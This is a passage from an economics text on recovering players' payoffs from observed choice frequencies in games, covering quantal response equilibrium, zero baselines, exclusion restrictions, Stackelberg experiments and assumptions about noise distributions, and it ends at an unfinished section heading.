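Even an economist who knew both m and δ would not know all of A's payoffs, because the zero payoff from staying out is an assumption. B's decision may change A's payoff from both actions equally, as in the example of A's shop in the next town. In general, a player's choice probabilities stay the same if we add to all of that player's payoffs an amount c(a₋ᵢ) that depends only on the opponents' actions.

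The bet on B's decision is fair only when B enters 60% of the time, so we could detect it if B's entry rate changed. Adding c does not affect behavior at any entry rate or precision, so we cannot recover c from any data on choices in this game.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can hide. In the version that Cooper and colleagues ran, mutual cooperation paid each player 8 and mutual defection paid 3.5. Take cooperation as the baseline and set its payoff to zero by subtracting 8 from both of a player's payoffs when the other player cooperates:

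| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | 3.5 |

Defecting still raises a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 3.5 against a defector, so the logit QRE are the same as before. But the game is no longer a dilemma, because mutual defection now gives each player 3.5 and mutual cooperation gives each player 0. Someone who took this table literally would conclude that a binding agreement to cooperate would make both players worse off, when it would actually raise each player's payoff from 3.5 to 8.

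### When a zero baseline distorts predictions

Economists fill this gap by convention, setting the baseline action's payoff to zero. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions this affects for a single decision maker. In a static problem, the convention is harmless if the new behavior depends only on payoff differences. This is true when a policy adds a known amount to an action's payoff or removes an action. It is generally not true when a policy changes different actions' payoffs by different percentages, or introduces a new action whose payoff is not a weighted average of existing ones.

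For example, hold B's entry rate at 60% and compare two policies toward A. An entry fee of 0.5 cuts A's expected payoff difference from 1.10 to 0.60 and its entry rate to 65%, whatever staying out is worth. But the effect of a tax that takes half of A's payoff from entering, and none of its payoff from staying out, depends on what staying out is worth. If staying out is worth 0, the tax cuts the value of entering from 1.10 to 0.55, and A enters 63% of the time. If staying out is worth 1, the tax cuts the value of entering from 2.10 to 1.05, so the difference is only 0.05 and A enters 51% of the time. A behaves identically in the two cases before the tax, so that behavior can't be used to predict the tax's effect. A tax that took half of A's payoff from both actions would be predictable, because it would halve the difference in either case.

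Welfare is harder to predict than behavior. Under the private-information reading with λ = 1, A's expected payoff before it learns its noise terms is, apart from a constant,

V = c + ln(1 + exp(U)),

where U is the expected payoff difference between entering and staying out, and c is now the expected payoff from staying out. If a policy leaves c unchanged, c cancels when the economist compares V before and after. For a single decision maker, the welfare effect of a known addition to payoffs is therefore identified. Gao finds a similar cancellation in the standard logit model of demand, where the change in consumer surplus in money terms does not depend on the normalization.

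In a game, c can change because the rival's behavior changes. In the subsidy example with δ = −2 for both firms, the subsidy for A lowers B's entry rate from 60% to 52%. With the payoff from staying out set to zero, A's gain from the policy is 0.96. If A's shop in the next town loses 3 whenever B enters here, the fall in B's entry rate adds a further 0.23 to A's gain, making the true gain 1.19. The zero baseline gives the right entry rates for both firms but leaves out about a fifth of A's gain.

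Dynamic models use more such conventions. In models of market entry and exit, economists often set the scrap value (what a firm recovers by selling its assets when it closes) to zero. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) proves that entry and exit decisions do not separately identify the scrap value, the cost of entry and the fixed cost of staying open. If economists set the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost equals the true entry cost minus the scrap value. In the paper's numerical example, firms buy land to enter and can sell it when they leave. When the price of land rises by one unit, the true entry cost also rises by one unit, but the estimated cost rises by only 0.04.

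This error does not affect the predicted effect of adding a known amount to the entry cost, but it matters if the policy changes how land prices evolve. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulated a market in which the average land price falls by 10%. At any current price, potential entrants become more willing to wait for cheaper land, and incumbents become more eager to sell before the price drops. The true probabilities of entering and of staying therefore both fall, but the model with a zero scrap value predicts that both will rise.

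Aguirregabiria and Suzuki extend their results to games with several firms, including the result that known additions to costs have identified effects. They mostly assume that data on prices and quantities have already revealed firms' variable profits, including the effect of rivals on them. In the duopoly example, raising the entry cost by a known amount had unpredictable effects because the economist has to infer the effect of rivals from entry and exit decisions alone.

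Such conventions have also affected conclusions about real policies. Paul Scott's earlier study of how American farmers use their land set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on farmland resale prices so they could test those restrictions, and they rejected them. The models with and without the restrictions predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a fertilizer tax.

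Recent papers propose alternatives to setting a payoff to zero. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) shows that assumptions about the shape of payoffs, such as costs that scale in proportion to input prices, can sometimes identify payoffs in dynamic models without normalizing any action's payoff. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) uses milder restrictions to bound outcomes such as average welfare, since the data may not determine a single value.

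## Restrictions and variation that make payoffs unique

To recover both m and δ, the economist needs either a second equation or one fewer unknown. Markets where the rival enters at a different rate provide a second equation. An assumption about the payoffs, for example that they are the same for both firms, removes an unknown. In what follows, the noise is logit with λ = 1 unless stated otherwise, firms are right about each other's entry rates, and all the data from one group of markets come from a single equilibrium.

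### Variables that shift only the rival's payoffs

Suppose that in a second group of markets, B's costs are higher because its nearest warehouse is farther away, while A's payoffs are the same as before. B now enters 20% of the time. A faces less competition and enters 87% of the time, so its log-odds are ln(0.87/0.13) ≈ 1.90. The economist has two equations:

m + 0.6δ = 1.10

m + 0.2δ = 1.90

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4δ = −0.80, so δ = −2 and m = 2.3. A earns 2.3 if it is alone in the market and 0.3 if it shares the market. Many other pairs of m and δ fit the first group of markets, but only this pair fits both groups.

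B's distance from its warehouse is a payoff shifter, and the assumption that it does not directly affect A's payoffs is an exclusion restriction. The distance plays the same role as the rainfall in Koopmans's market, which shifts supply but does not affect demand. Any other event that changed B's entry rate without changing A's payoffs could be used in the same way, including a switch from one equilibrium to another.

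Even with the second group of markets, the economist cannot recover B's payoffs, because B's base payoff differs between the two groups, leaving two equations with three unknowns. The economist would need a variable that shifts only A's payoffs. Aradillas-Lopez (2012), in *Pairwise-difference estimation of incomplete information games*, therefore assumes that each player has its own payoff shifter.

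Bajari and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Player i's payoffs are identified under four conditions:

1. The noise is independent across players and actions, and the economist knows its distribution.
2. Player i's baseline action pays zero whatever the rivals do.
3. The rivals' shifters do not enter player i's payoffs.
4. For each value of player i's own shifters, the rivals' shifters take enough different values to make the matrix of the rivals' choice probabilities invertible.

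The last is the rank condition. The matrix has a row for each situation and a column for each combination of the rivals' actions. For A, it is:

| | B enters | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First group of markets | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second group of markets | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A square matrix is invertible if its determinant is not zero. Here the determinant is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the difference between B's two entry rates. With one rival and two actions, the rank condition therefore requires only that B's entry rate change.

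The economist needs more situations when there are more rivals. If A has two rivals, B and C, its table has four unknown payoffs, and the economist needs four situations. With nine rivals, the number is 512. A shifter that varies continuously, such as distance, can supply many situations, but they may still not be enough to recover the payoffs. If B and C use the same warehouse and always enter at the same rate, the probability that only B enters always equals the probability that only C enters. Two columns of the matrix are then identical, and the economist cannot separate the harm that B does alone from the harm that C does alone, however many markets are observed.

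In practice, economists use many situations at once. Bajari and colleagues use least squares to regress the expected payoffs recovered from a player's choices on the rivals' estimated probabilities, giving more weight to markets where the player's own characteristics are similar. In the game between A and B, this amounts to fitting a line to a plot of A's log-odds against B's entry rate. The line's height at an entry rate of zero is m, and its slope is δ.

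### How much the rival's behavior has to vary

When the rank condition holds, the equations have a unique solution, but the estimate of it can still be imprecise. If the economist observes 400 markets in each group, the standard errors of A's log-odds are 0.12 and 0.15. The standard error of their difference is √(0.12² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.19. Dividing by 0.4, the gap between B's entry rates, gives a standard error for δ of 0.47, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.9 to −1.1. This calculation treats B's entry rates as known. If the economist estimates them from the same markets, the standard error rises to 0.50.

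The error grows quickly as B's two rates approach each other. In the table, B enters 60% of the time in the first group, and the true payoffs are m = 2.3 and δ = −2.

| B's entry rate in the second group | A's entry rate there | Standard error of δ with 400 markets per group | Markets per group needed for a standard error of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 0.47 | 400 |
| 40% | 82% | 0.87 | 1,400 |
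| 50% | 79% | 1.7 | 5,100 |
| 59% | 75% | 16 | 480,000 |

The rank condition holds in every row, but in the last row no one could tell from a realistic sample whether B helps or hurts A.

The extra effect of two rivals entering together is harder to estimate than the effect of each rival separately. Suppose A's rivals are B and C, and A's payoff when both enter includes an extra term κ on top of their separate effects. To find κ, the economist has to compare A's log-odds across all four combinations of a high or low entry rate for B and a high or low entry rate for C. Moving B from its low rate to its high rate changes A's log-odds by one amount when C's rate is high and another when it is low. The difference between these amounts is κ times the gap between B's two rates times the gap between C's. If both gaps are 0.4, the economist divides this difference by 0.16 to get κ. Halving both gaps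 doubles the standard error of B's separate effect but quadruples that of κ, so estimating κ as precisely as before takes sixteen times as many markets.

*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) draws the same distinction for games played over time. It measures both how many distinct rival strategies the economist must observe to identify payoffs and how fast the information vanishes as those strategies become more alike. An assumption about payoffs can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The easy case is the assumption that each rival affects payoffs separately. The paper also finds that differences in how market conditions evolve cannot substitute for differences in what the rival does.

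### When the exclusion restriction is false

Jeong (2025), in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, gives costs, technology and product quality as examples of variables that affect one firm's payoffs, while market size, population and consumer preferences affect every firm's. Jeong also describes the exclusion restriction as common in the literature and not a strong assumption. Its strength depends on the variable, however. If B's costs are higher in the second group of markets because local wages are higher, A pays those wages too, so they affect both firms' payoffs and violate the restriction.

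A small violation can cause a large error in δ, because the error equals the difference in A's base payoff between the two groups of markets divided by 0.4. If wages lower A's base payoff by 0.5 in the second group, the true δ is −3.25 rather than −2. If A's base payoff is instead 0.8 higher in the second group, the true δ is zero, and A enters more often there only because those markets are better for it.

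A variable that describes only B can still affect A's payoff when the two firms compete. A better product lets B take more customers from A, and lower running costs let B charge lower prices. Suppose B's higher costs make B only half as harmful to A in the second group. Then A's equations give δ ≈ −1.6 in the first group and −0.8 in the second, and the economist's value of −2 is wrong for both. A one-off cost of entry is a safer choice, because B has already paid it by the time the firms compete.

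In a dynamic game, the rival's previous action can serve as a shifter. Hao and colleagues consider payoffs that depend on every firm's current action and on the firm's own previous action, but not on its rivals' previous actions. A rival that was active last year does not pay the entry cost again, so it is more likely to be active now. These restrictions are just enough to identify payoffs if the economist also knows the payoff from one action and how firms discount the future, and if a rank condition holds. The exclusion would fail if B's presence last year directly affected A's payoff this year, for instance by making local shoppers loyal to B.

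Detecting a false exclusion restriction takes at least three groups of markets, because some m and δ will fit any two equations. If B enters 40% of the time in the third group, A should enter about 82% of the time there, and a rate of 70% across 400 markets would mean that at least one assumption is wrong. A false restriction can still pass this test. If whatever discourages B also changes A's base payoff in proportion to B's entry rate, the three points still lie on a straight line, but its slope is not δ.

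### Opponents who commit to a strategy

In market data, B's entry rate is an equilibrium outcome. It usually changes because somebody's payoffs have changed, so the economist has to argue that A's have not. Someone who controls B can avoid this argument by choosing B's strategy to learn about A.

This setting is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. Suppose the government owns B and announces that B will enter 400 markets and stay out of another 400, chosen by lottery. With the payoffs above, A enters 57% of the markets with B and 91% of those without B. The log-odds are 0.3 and 2.3, which are A's two payoffs from entering, so we don't need to solve a system of equations. The standard error of δ is 0.20, less than half the earlier figure, because the gap between B's entry rates is now 1 rather than 0.4.

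The lottery makes it unlikely that the two groups of markets differ much in other ways. B's own payoffs don't affect the result, and the government can make B do things it would never do in equilibrium, such as entering every time.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) prove the general result for a follower with logit responses and a known λ in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*. A leader with J actions can recover all the follower's payoff differences from the follower's choice probabilities under J linearly independent strategies, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. J strategies are enough however many actions the follower has, because each response gives one equation for every follower action other than the baseline. The simplest set has the leader play each action with certainty in turn. Wu and colleagues recommend it because other sets can magnify sampling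 errors when the economist inverts the matrix of strategies.

If the follower almost always makes the same choice against one of the leader's strategies, the log-odds are hard to estimate. The algorithm then replaces that strategy with an even mixture of it and a random one, which may lead the follower to make its rarer choices more often.

Noise in the follower's choices helps the leader recover the follower's payoffs. A follower who always chose the best action would reveal only which action that was, and the leader would have to search for the strategies at which the follower switched. Wu and colleagues cite earlier results in which the number of observations needed for this search can grow exponentially with the size of the game. They also give an example in which the follower gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from another, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower would never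 choose the first action, so the leader could not learn how much worse it is. A logit follower with λ = 8 would choose it 31% of the time, and dividing the log-odds of the second action over the first by λ gives the payoff difference of 0.1.

Fewer strategies are enough if payoffs have a simpler structure. *Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) studies security games, such as rangers protecting wildlife from poachers. The defender protects each target t with some probability x, and the attacker's payoff from that target is wₜx + cₜ. With n targets and one of the c terms set to zero, there are 2n − 1 unknowns. Each defender strategy gives n − 1 equations, so two strategies give 2n − 2, which is one too few, and three are enough for any number of targets.

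For any target t, each of the three strategies gives a point whose coordinates are the probability of protecting t and the probability of protecting the target whose c is zero. The equations have a unique solution exactly when the three points form a triangle rather than lie on a line. The thinner the triangle, the more attacks the defender has to observe.

Haghtalab and colleagues checked this with data from two sets of experiments in which people played the attacker against five defender strategies. They estimated the attackers' payoffs once from the three most different strategies and once from the three most similar. The estimate from the most different strategies predicted the attacks better in 19 of 22 games in one data set and in 7 of 8 in the other. Each game had only 30 to 50 attacks, too few for the researchers to run statistical tests.

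*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) extends the approach to followers who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as prices or speeds, and lets the leader pick its actions to learn about the follower's costs.

These methods assume that the follower knows the leader's strategy. Poachers see rangers on particular days, not the probabilities behind the schedule. Historical records also lack these probabilities, and Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating all the patrols from one winter as draws from a single strategy. If the rangers changed their habits in January, the estimated payoffs will be wrong. The follower is less likely to misunderstand the strategy if the leader plays one action with certainty, which is another reason Wu and colleagues give for doing so.

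The leader can test some of these assumptions. In the example, the government could announce a lottery that gives B a 50% chance of entering each market. A should then enter about 79% of the time. A different rate would suggest that A distrusts the announcement or does not weigh payoffs by their probabilities. The government could also repeat its first strategy at the end of the experiment to check whether A's payoffs had changed.

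Deception is harder to detect. A follower who knows that the leader is learning can behave as if it had different payoffs, and *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers followers who do so consistently. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that a follower can always compute, in a reasonable time, the false payoffs that serve it best. Both papers assume exact best responses, but a follower could also imitate the logit responses of an honest follower with the false payoffs, and no amount of choice data would then reveal the deception. The risk is greatest with a single large opponent that expects to meet the leader again, whereas one shopper among millions has little to gain from misleading an online seller about prices.

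### Assuming that rivals have similar effects

An economist can also reduce the number of unknowns. The most common assumption is that each additional rival changes a firm's payoff by the same amount. This leaves two unknowns, which two situations are enough to identify. Aradillas-López lists many studies that assume a constant strategic effect, including studies of airlines' entry decisions, the location of video stores and the timing of radio commercials. Aradillas-López and Gandhi (2016) observe that most econometric work on static games either restricts strategic effects in a way like this or allows players only a few actions.

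The assumption that each competitor has the same effect is false if the first does more harm than the second, as it would if two firms were enough to start a price war. Suppose A earns 3 alone, 1 with one rival and 0.5 with two. In one group of markets each rival enters 20% of the time, and in another each enters 60% of the time. A's expected payoff from entering is 2.26 in the first group and 1.14 in the second. An economist who assumes a constant effect would conclude that A earns 2.82 alone and loses 1.40 for each rival, and so earns 0.02 when both are present instead of 0.5.

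More variation in rivals' entry rates can reveal the mistake, but only if the range is wide enough. In a third group where each rival enters 40% of the time, A would enter 84% of the time, and the constant-effect model predicts 85%. In a group where each rival enters 90% of the time, A would enter 65% of the time, but the model predicts 57%. Aradillas-Lopez provides a formal test of constant-effect models that works without knowing the noise distribution. A rejection would not show which of the model's assumptions is wrong.

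Symmetry also removes unknowns. If A and B have the same strategic effect but different base payoffs, the δ of −2 recovered from A's behavior also applies to B. B's log-odds then imply a base payoff for B of 1.91 in the first group of markets and 0.35 in the second, without requiring a variable that shifts A's payoffs.

If the firms also have the same base payoff, the original frequencies alone are enough. A's equation is m + 0.6δ = 1.10 and B's is m + 0.75δ = 0.41, so δ = −4.6 and m = 3.9. This estimate is suspect because the assumption leaves strong competition as the only explanation for the firms' different entry rates. Log-odds rise by more than 4 for each unit of probability, so the equations give a δ below −4 whenever the rates differ. If A has lower costs than B, the true effect could be −2 or zero, and the economist could not detect the error from one set of frequencies. If the two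 firms enter at the same rate, their equations are identical, so assuming symmetry does not help.

### Zero-sum payoffs

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table describes both players' payoffs. This restriction is strong, but by itself it never identifies payoffs from one equilibrium.

Suppose one player has J actions and the other has L, where J and L are at least two. Without the restriction, the two players' shortfalls add up to 2(J − 1)(L − 1), by the count in the previous section.

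With the restriction:

1. The shared table has JL entries. Adding the same constant to all of them changes neither player's behavior, which leaves JL − 1 unknowns. Adding a constant to only one column would no longer be harmless, because it would change the other player's payoff differences.
2. The players' log-odds still give (J − 1) + (L − 1) equations.
3. The shortfall is JL − 1 − (J − 1) − (L − 1) = (J − 1)(L − 1).

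The restriction therefore halves the shortfall but always leaves at least one unknown. In a football penalty kick, for example, the kicker and the goalkeeper might each choose left half the time and right half the time. These frequencies fit a game in which the kicker gains 1 from choosing the opposite side to the goalkeeper and loses 1 from choosing the same side. They fit equally well if the gain and loss are both 100 or both zero.

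The payoff shifters described above cannot supply the missing equations, because no variable in a zero-sum game can change one player's payoff without changing the other's in the opposite direction. A known change to the shared payoff table could help. For instance, the goalkeeper's club might pay the kicker's club a bonus of known size whenever the kicker shoots left. This would add two equations and no unknowns.

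Real games may only look zero-sum. Two firms that divide a fixed number of customers also have costs, and a goalkeeper may fear looking foolish more than conceding a goal. The players may also differ in precision, in which case their payoffs would not sum to zero when measured in units of each player's noise, and the ratio of the two precisions would be another unknown. A researcher can't detect any of these problems from a single set of frequencies, because some zero-sum table fits any frequencies in which every action has positive probability.

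### Relying on the shape of the logit curve

Often, every variable an economist observes, such as market size, affects both firms. Suppose firm A's payoff from entering is α + βx + δq, where x is market size and q is firm B's entry rate. Since B also prefers large markets, q rises with x. If q were exactly a + bx for some numbers a and b, A's log-odds of entering would be (α + δa) + (β + δb)x. The economist could then estimate only an intercept and a slope, which are not enough to determine the three unknowns α, β and δ. Bajari and colleagues describe this collinearity between market characteristics and predicted rival behavior as a key problem for identification, and exclusion restrictions as the standard solution.

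However, q cannot be exactly linear over a wide range, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. As markets grow, B's entry rate levels off while x keeps rising, and this difference can separate δ from β.

In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) study logit models in which people want to conform to those around them. Blume, Brock and colleagues explain identification in a survey of such models. A person's payoff difference between two actions depends on the group's characteristics and its expected average choice. Because the average choice has upper and lower limits, it cannot be a linear function of a group characteristic that has none, so the two effects can be separately identified. Blume and colleagues note that the characteristic need not be unlimited, as long as it varies enough for its relationship with the average choice to be visibly curved.

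Comparing two pairs of firms helps show how much variation is enough. In the first pair, A and B are identical, with α = 1, β = 1 and δ = −2, and always enter at the same rate. In the second, the firms ignore each other, and each has a payoff from entering of 0.68x.

| Market size x | Entry rate with competition | Entry rate without competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.61 | 60.0% | 60.1% |
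| 1.25 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1.99 | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| 3.00 | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| 3.84 | 95.0% | 93.2% |

If the data cover only markets with entry rates between 50% and 70%, distinguishing the two cases would take hundreds of thousands of markets. Larger markets help, but the only evidence of competition there is that A's log-odds rise faster with size, by about 0.91 per unit of x at the bottom of the table compared with 0.67 at the top. Economies of scale could produce the same pattern in firms that ignored each other. For any δ, including zero, some curved relationship between payoffs and market size fits all the entry rates perfectly, so the estimate of δ depends on the assumption that payoffs rise linearly with market size.

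An economist can at least check how much an estimate depends on this assumption by adding a squared term in market size to the payoff. If the estimate of δ changes a lot or its standard error becomes very large, most of the information came from the assumed shape. With a good payoff shifter, the squared term should matter much less, because B's entry rate also varies among markets of the same size.

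Blume and colleagues show that identification also fails if each group has an unrestricted, unobserved effect of its own. Whatever the true social effect is, the economist can set it to zero and add its contribution to the unobserved term without changing the behavior that the model predicts. In the entry game, both firms might often enter a town because they benefit from each other's presence or because the town has an excellent location that the data omit.

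If the unobserved effect is constant over time, the economist can remove it by observing the same groups repeatedly and comparing each group with itself in different periods. Under the survey's other conditions, this identifies the social effect up to the scale of the noise, along with the effects of characteristics that change, but not the effects of group characteristics that stay fixed. The comparison fails if the unobserved factor changes between periods, for example because a new motorway junction opens.

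## When the distribution of the noise is unknown

The economist assumed logit noise when recovering m = 2.3 and δ = −2 from firm A's entry rates. A similar distribution would have given similar answers. If the net noise is normal with the same standard deviation, the same entry rates give m ≈ 2.45 and δ ≈ −2.05. But nobody observes the noise, and if it can have any distribution, we can't infer anything about A's payoffs from its entry rate in one group of markets.

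### Why any frequencies can fit any payoffs

This follows from the theorem of Haile and colleagues that, in any finite game with known payoffs, a tailored noise distribution can make any strictly positive choice probabilities a QRE. The theorem still holds if the noise must have a mean of zero and meet either one of these conditions:

- The noise terms on a player's different actions are independent of each other.
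- The noise terms on a player's different actions have the same distribution, though they may be correlated.

Logit noise meets both conditions at once.

For example, suppose that action a pays a player 2 less than action b, given what the opponents do. Under the logit response, the player would choose a less than half the time. The following noise makes the player choose it 90% of the time:

1. Draw a number uniformly between −15 and 15, and let this be b's noise.
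2. Add 3 to get a's noise. If the result is above 15, subtract 30, as if the numbers from −15 to 15 lay on a circle. Each action's noise is then uniform between −15 and 15, with a mean of zero.
3. If b's noise is below 12, a's noise is 3 higher, which outweighs the payoff disadvantage of 2. The player chooses a. This happens with probability 27/30 = 0.9.
4. If b's noise is above 12, a's noise is 27 lower, and the player chooses b.

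On a circle from −κ to κ, the player chooses a with probability 1 − 3/(2κ), which is 60% when κ = 3.75. The payoff disadvantage can also be as large as we like. If a's payoff were 200 less than b's, an offset of 300 on a circle from −1,500 to 1,500 would again give 90%.

Independent noise can do the same. Let a's noise be 3 with probability 0.9 and −27 with probability 0.1, and let b's noise be 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Both noises have mean zero, and a wins whenever its noise is 3. Haile and colleagues use two-valued noise like this to keep the proof simple and note that smooth mixtures of normal distributions also work.

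To extend the argument to a game, we hold the opponents' probabilities at their observed values, which fixes each player's expected payoffs. We can then construct suitable noise for one player at a time. Every player responds to the others' observed probabilities, so the result is a QRE.

### What this means for hidden payoffs

Suppose m = −50 and δ = 0, so that A loses 50 on average whenever it enters. Some noise with a mean of zero would still make A enter 75% of the time. A would usually draw a value large enough to offset the loss and occasionally draw a very large negative one. An economist who rules out such noise as absurd is imposing a restriction that has to come from outside the data. A's entry rate confines m and δ to a line if the noise is logit, but it is consistent with every pair of values if the noise is unrestricted. Haile and colleagues call this a more negative result than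 a failure of identification, because the frequencies carry no information about payoffs.

Being able to refute a model doesn't imply being able to identify its payoffs, or the reverse. But the theorem connects the two in one direction, because if every payoff table is compatible with every set of frequencies, then no set of frequencies can rule out any payoff table.

Haile and colleagues conclude that a test of QRE needs further assumptions about the noise, but they don't regard the theorem as a criticism of QRE. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) uses the theorem to motivate a different model, in which players evaluate their payoffs optimistically, and proves that some choice frequencies would contradict that model.

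### Ranking payoffs without measuring them

Goeree and colleagues responded to an early draft of the theorem by restricting how players choose instead of restricting the noise directly. In their regular QRE, choice probabilities satisfy four axioms:

1. **Interiority:** every action has a positive probability.
2. **Continuity:** the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
3. **Responsiveness:** if one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
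4. **Monotonicity:** a player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

Monotonicity rules out the circle example and lets the economist rank a player's actions by payoff. A enters more often than it stays out, so m + 0.6δ must be positive. The retailer that opens a small shop in 50% of towns, a large shop in 30% and no shop in 20% must earn most from small shops and least from staying out. But the differences between these payoffs could be 0.01 or 1,000.

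A ranking can still narrow down a payoff in a game. Goeree and colleagues study a version of matching pennies in which Row has the following payoffs:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | X | −1 |
| Row plays Down | −1 | 1 |

Column gets −1 at Up-Left and Down-Right and 1 otherwise. If X = 9, monotonicity requires Row to play Up at least half the time and Column to play Left between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time, which leaves only 16.7% of the possible combinations of choice probabilities. A logit QRE can produce almost all of these remaining combinations if the players may differ in precision.

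Now suppose an economist doesn't know X but sees Row play Up 60% of the time and Column play Left 30% of the time. Up must have the higher expected payoff, so 0.3X − 0.7 > −0.3 + 0.7, which means X is above 3.67. The frequencies give no upper limit on X.

Goeree and colleagues show that monotonicity holds if the noise can take any value and is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the actions' labels leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent, identically distributed noise is exchangeable, and so is normal noise with equal means, variances and correlations. With only two actions, it is enough for the net noise to be equally likely to favor either action, which is a weaker condition.

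With three actions, monotonicity can fail if some payoffs are noisier than others. In one of their examples, the actions pay 1, 2 and 3, and the noise has a variance of 10 on the worst action and 0.01 on the other two. The worst action is then chosen about 26% of the time, and the middle action almost never. The same could happen to the retailer if the prospects of large shops vary more from town to town than those of small shops.

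In 2005, Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people violate monotonicity. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (2019), Friedman and Ward tested the axioms in the laboratory by recording subjects' beliefs as well as their actions. They found systematic violations, which could reflect the way subjects value money.

When the noise is exchangeable, choice frequencies can reveal a little more than the ranking of payoffs. Suppose a player chooses three actions 3%, 35% and 62% of the time. Velez and Brown (2019) show in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* that the middle action's payoff must then be closer to the best payoff than to the worst. They explain this with an example in which the noise always consists of the same three values, low, medium and high, and a fair die roll picks one of the six ways to assign them to the actions.

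1. The middle action can't win if the best action has higher noise. This leaves only three results in which the middle action could win.
2. In one of the three, the worst action has high noise, the middle action medium and the best action low. To win here, the middle action must have a payoff advantage over the worst that exceeds the gap between high and medium noise.
3. In another, the middle action has high noise and the best action medium. If the best action's advantage over the middle is at least as large as the middle's advantage over the worst, the middle action can't win both this result and the previous one.
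4. The middle action therefore wins at most two times in six. If the player chooses it more than a third of the time, its payoff must be closer to the best.

Velez and Brown treat this as a warning. A player could satisfy monotonicity and still choose the middle action 35% of the time when its payoff is closer to the worst action's payoff than to the best's. No model that adds noise to payoffs and always implies monotonicity could produce that behavior, so an economist who used one to study this player's choices would get the sizes of the payoff gaps wrong.

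### Holding the noise fixed across games

Another approach allows any noise distribution but assumes that it stays the same when payoffs change. This assumption, which Haile and colleagues call invariance, makes behavior in different games comparable, although a single game is still uninformative on its own.

They derive a test from it that compares two games with the same actions and different payoffs. The test ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rise from the first game to the second. The probability of the most improved action must not fall, and neither must the combined probability of the top two, the top three and so on. For instance, suppose a new road adds 1 to the retailer's payoff from a small shop, 0.5 to its payoff from a large shop and nothing to its payoff from staying out. The retailer can't open small shops less often than before, or open shops of either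 kind less often in total, but it may open large shops less often.

The reason is that any noise draw that led a player to choose one of the most improved actions before the payoffs changed still leads the player to choose one of them afterward. If the noise distribution also changed, this would no longer restrict the frequencies.

When the payoffs are hidden, the economist can use the same reasoning in reverse. A enters 75% of markets in the group where B enters 60%, and 87% in the group where B enters 20%. If A's noise has the same distribution in both groups, A's expected payoff from entering must be higher in the second. A's payoff table is the same in both, so δ must be negative, which means that competition hurts A. The economist can conclude this without knowing the shape of the noise distribution.

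Invariance is a strong assumption when stakes change. As Goeree and colleagues point out, a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. Haile and colleagues cite auction experiments in which a formal test rejected a fixed noise distribution, and others in which the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. Haile and colleagues find it more plausible that a player's noise stays the same when only other players' payoffs change. The comparison between the two groups of markets requires only this weaker assumption.

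### A laboratory test of fixed noise

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a formal test that does not require a particular noise distribution. For two games, it checks whether

Σ [U′(a) − U(a)] × [p′(a) − p(a)] ≥ 0,

where U and p are an action's expected payoff and probability in one game, and U′ and p′ are those in the other. Probability must, on balance, move toward the actions whose payoffs rise the most. With three or more games and three or more actions, comparing the games in cycles gives further inequalities that comparing pairs would miss.

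The researchers recruited 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, to play card-matching games with three cards. The four games differed only in the Row player's payoffs. Subjects played two or all four games, for 10 or 20 rounds each, against a new random opponent in every round. The four games gave 20 inequalities for each role, or 40 in all.

Melo and colleagues rejected QRE when they pooled all the subjects. The test statistic was 68.2, against a 5% critical value of 30.0, and all of the violation came from behavior in the Row role. When they tested each subject separately, which allows the noise to differ between people, they rejected QRE for only 29 of the 96.

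The other 67 subjects provide only weak support for QRE. Each played few rounds, and the average subject's choices violated about 42% of the inequalities, though often by amounts that could be due to chance. The individual tests also check only whether each person responded sensibly to a stand-in for the opponent's behavior, such as that person's own choices in the opposite role, so they don't show whether the players were in equilibrium.

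The rejection in the pooled data also does not necessarily mean that QRE is false. Melo and colleagues note that they tested it jointly with the assumptions that subjects are risk-neutral, that the noise is invariant and that the data come from a single equilibrium. Allowing for risk aversion made little difference.

### How a cost can trace out the noise

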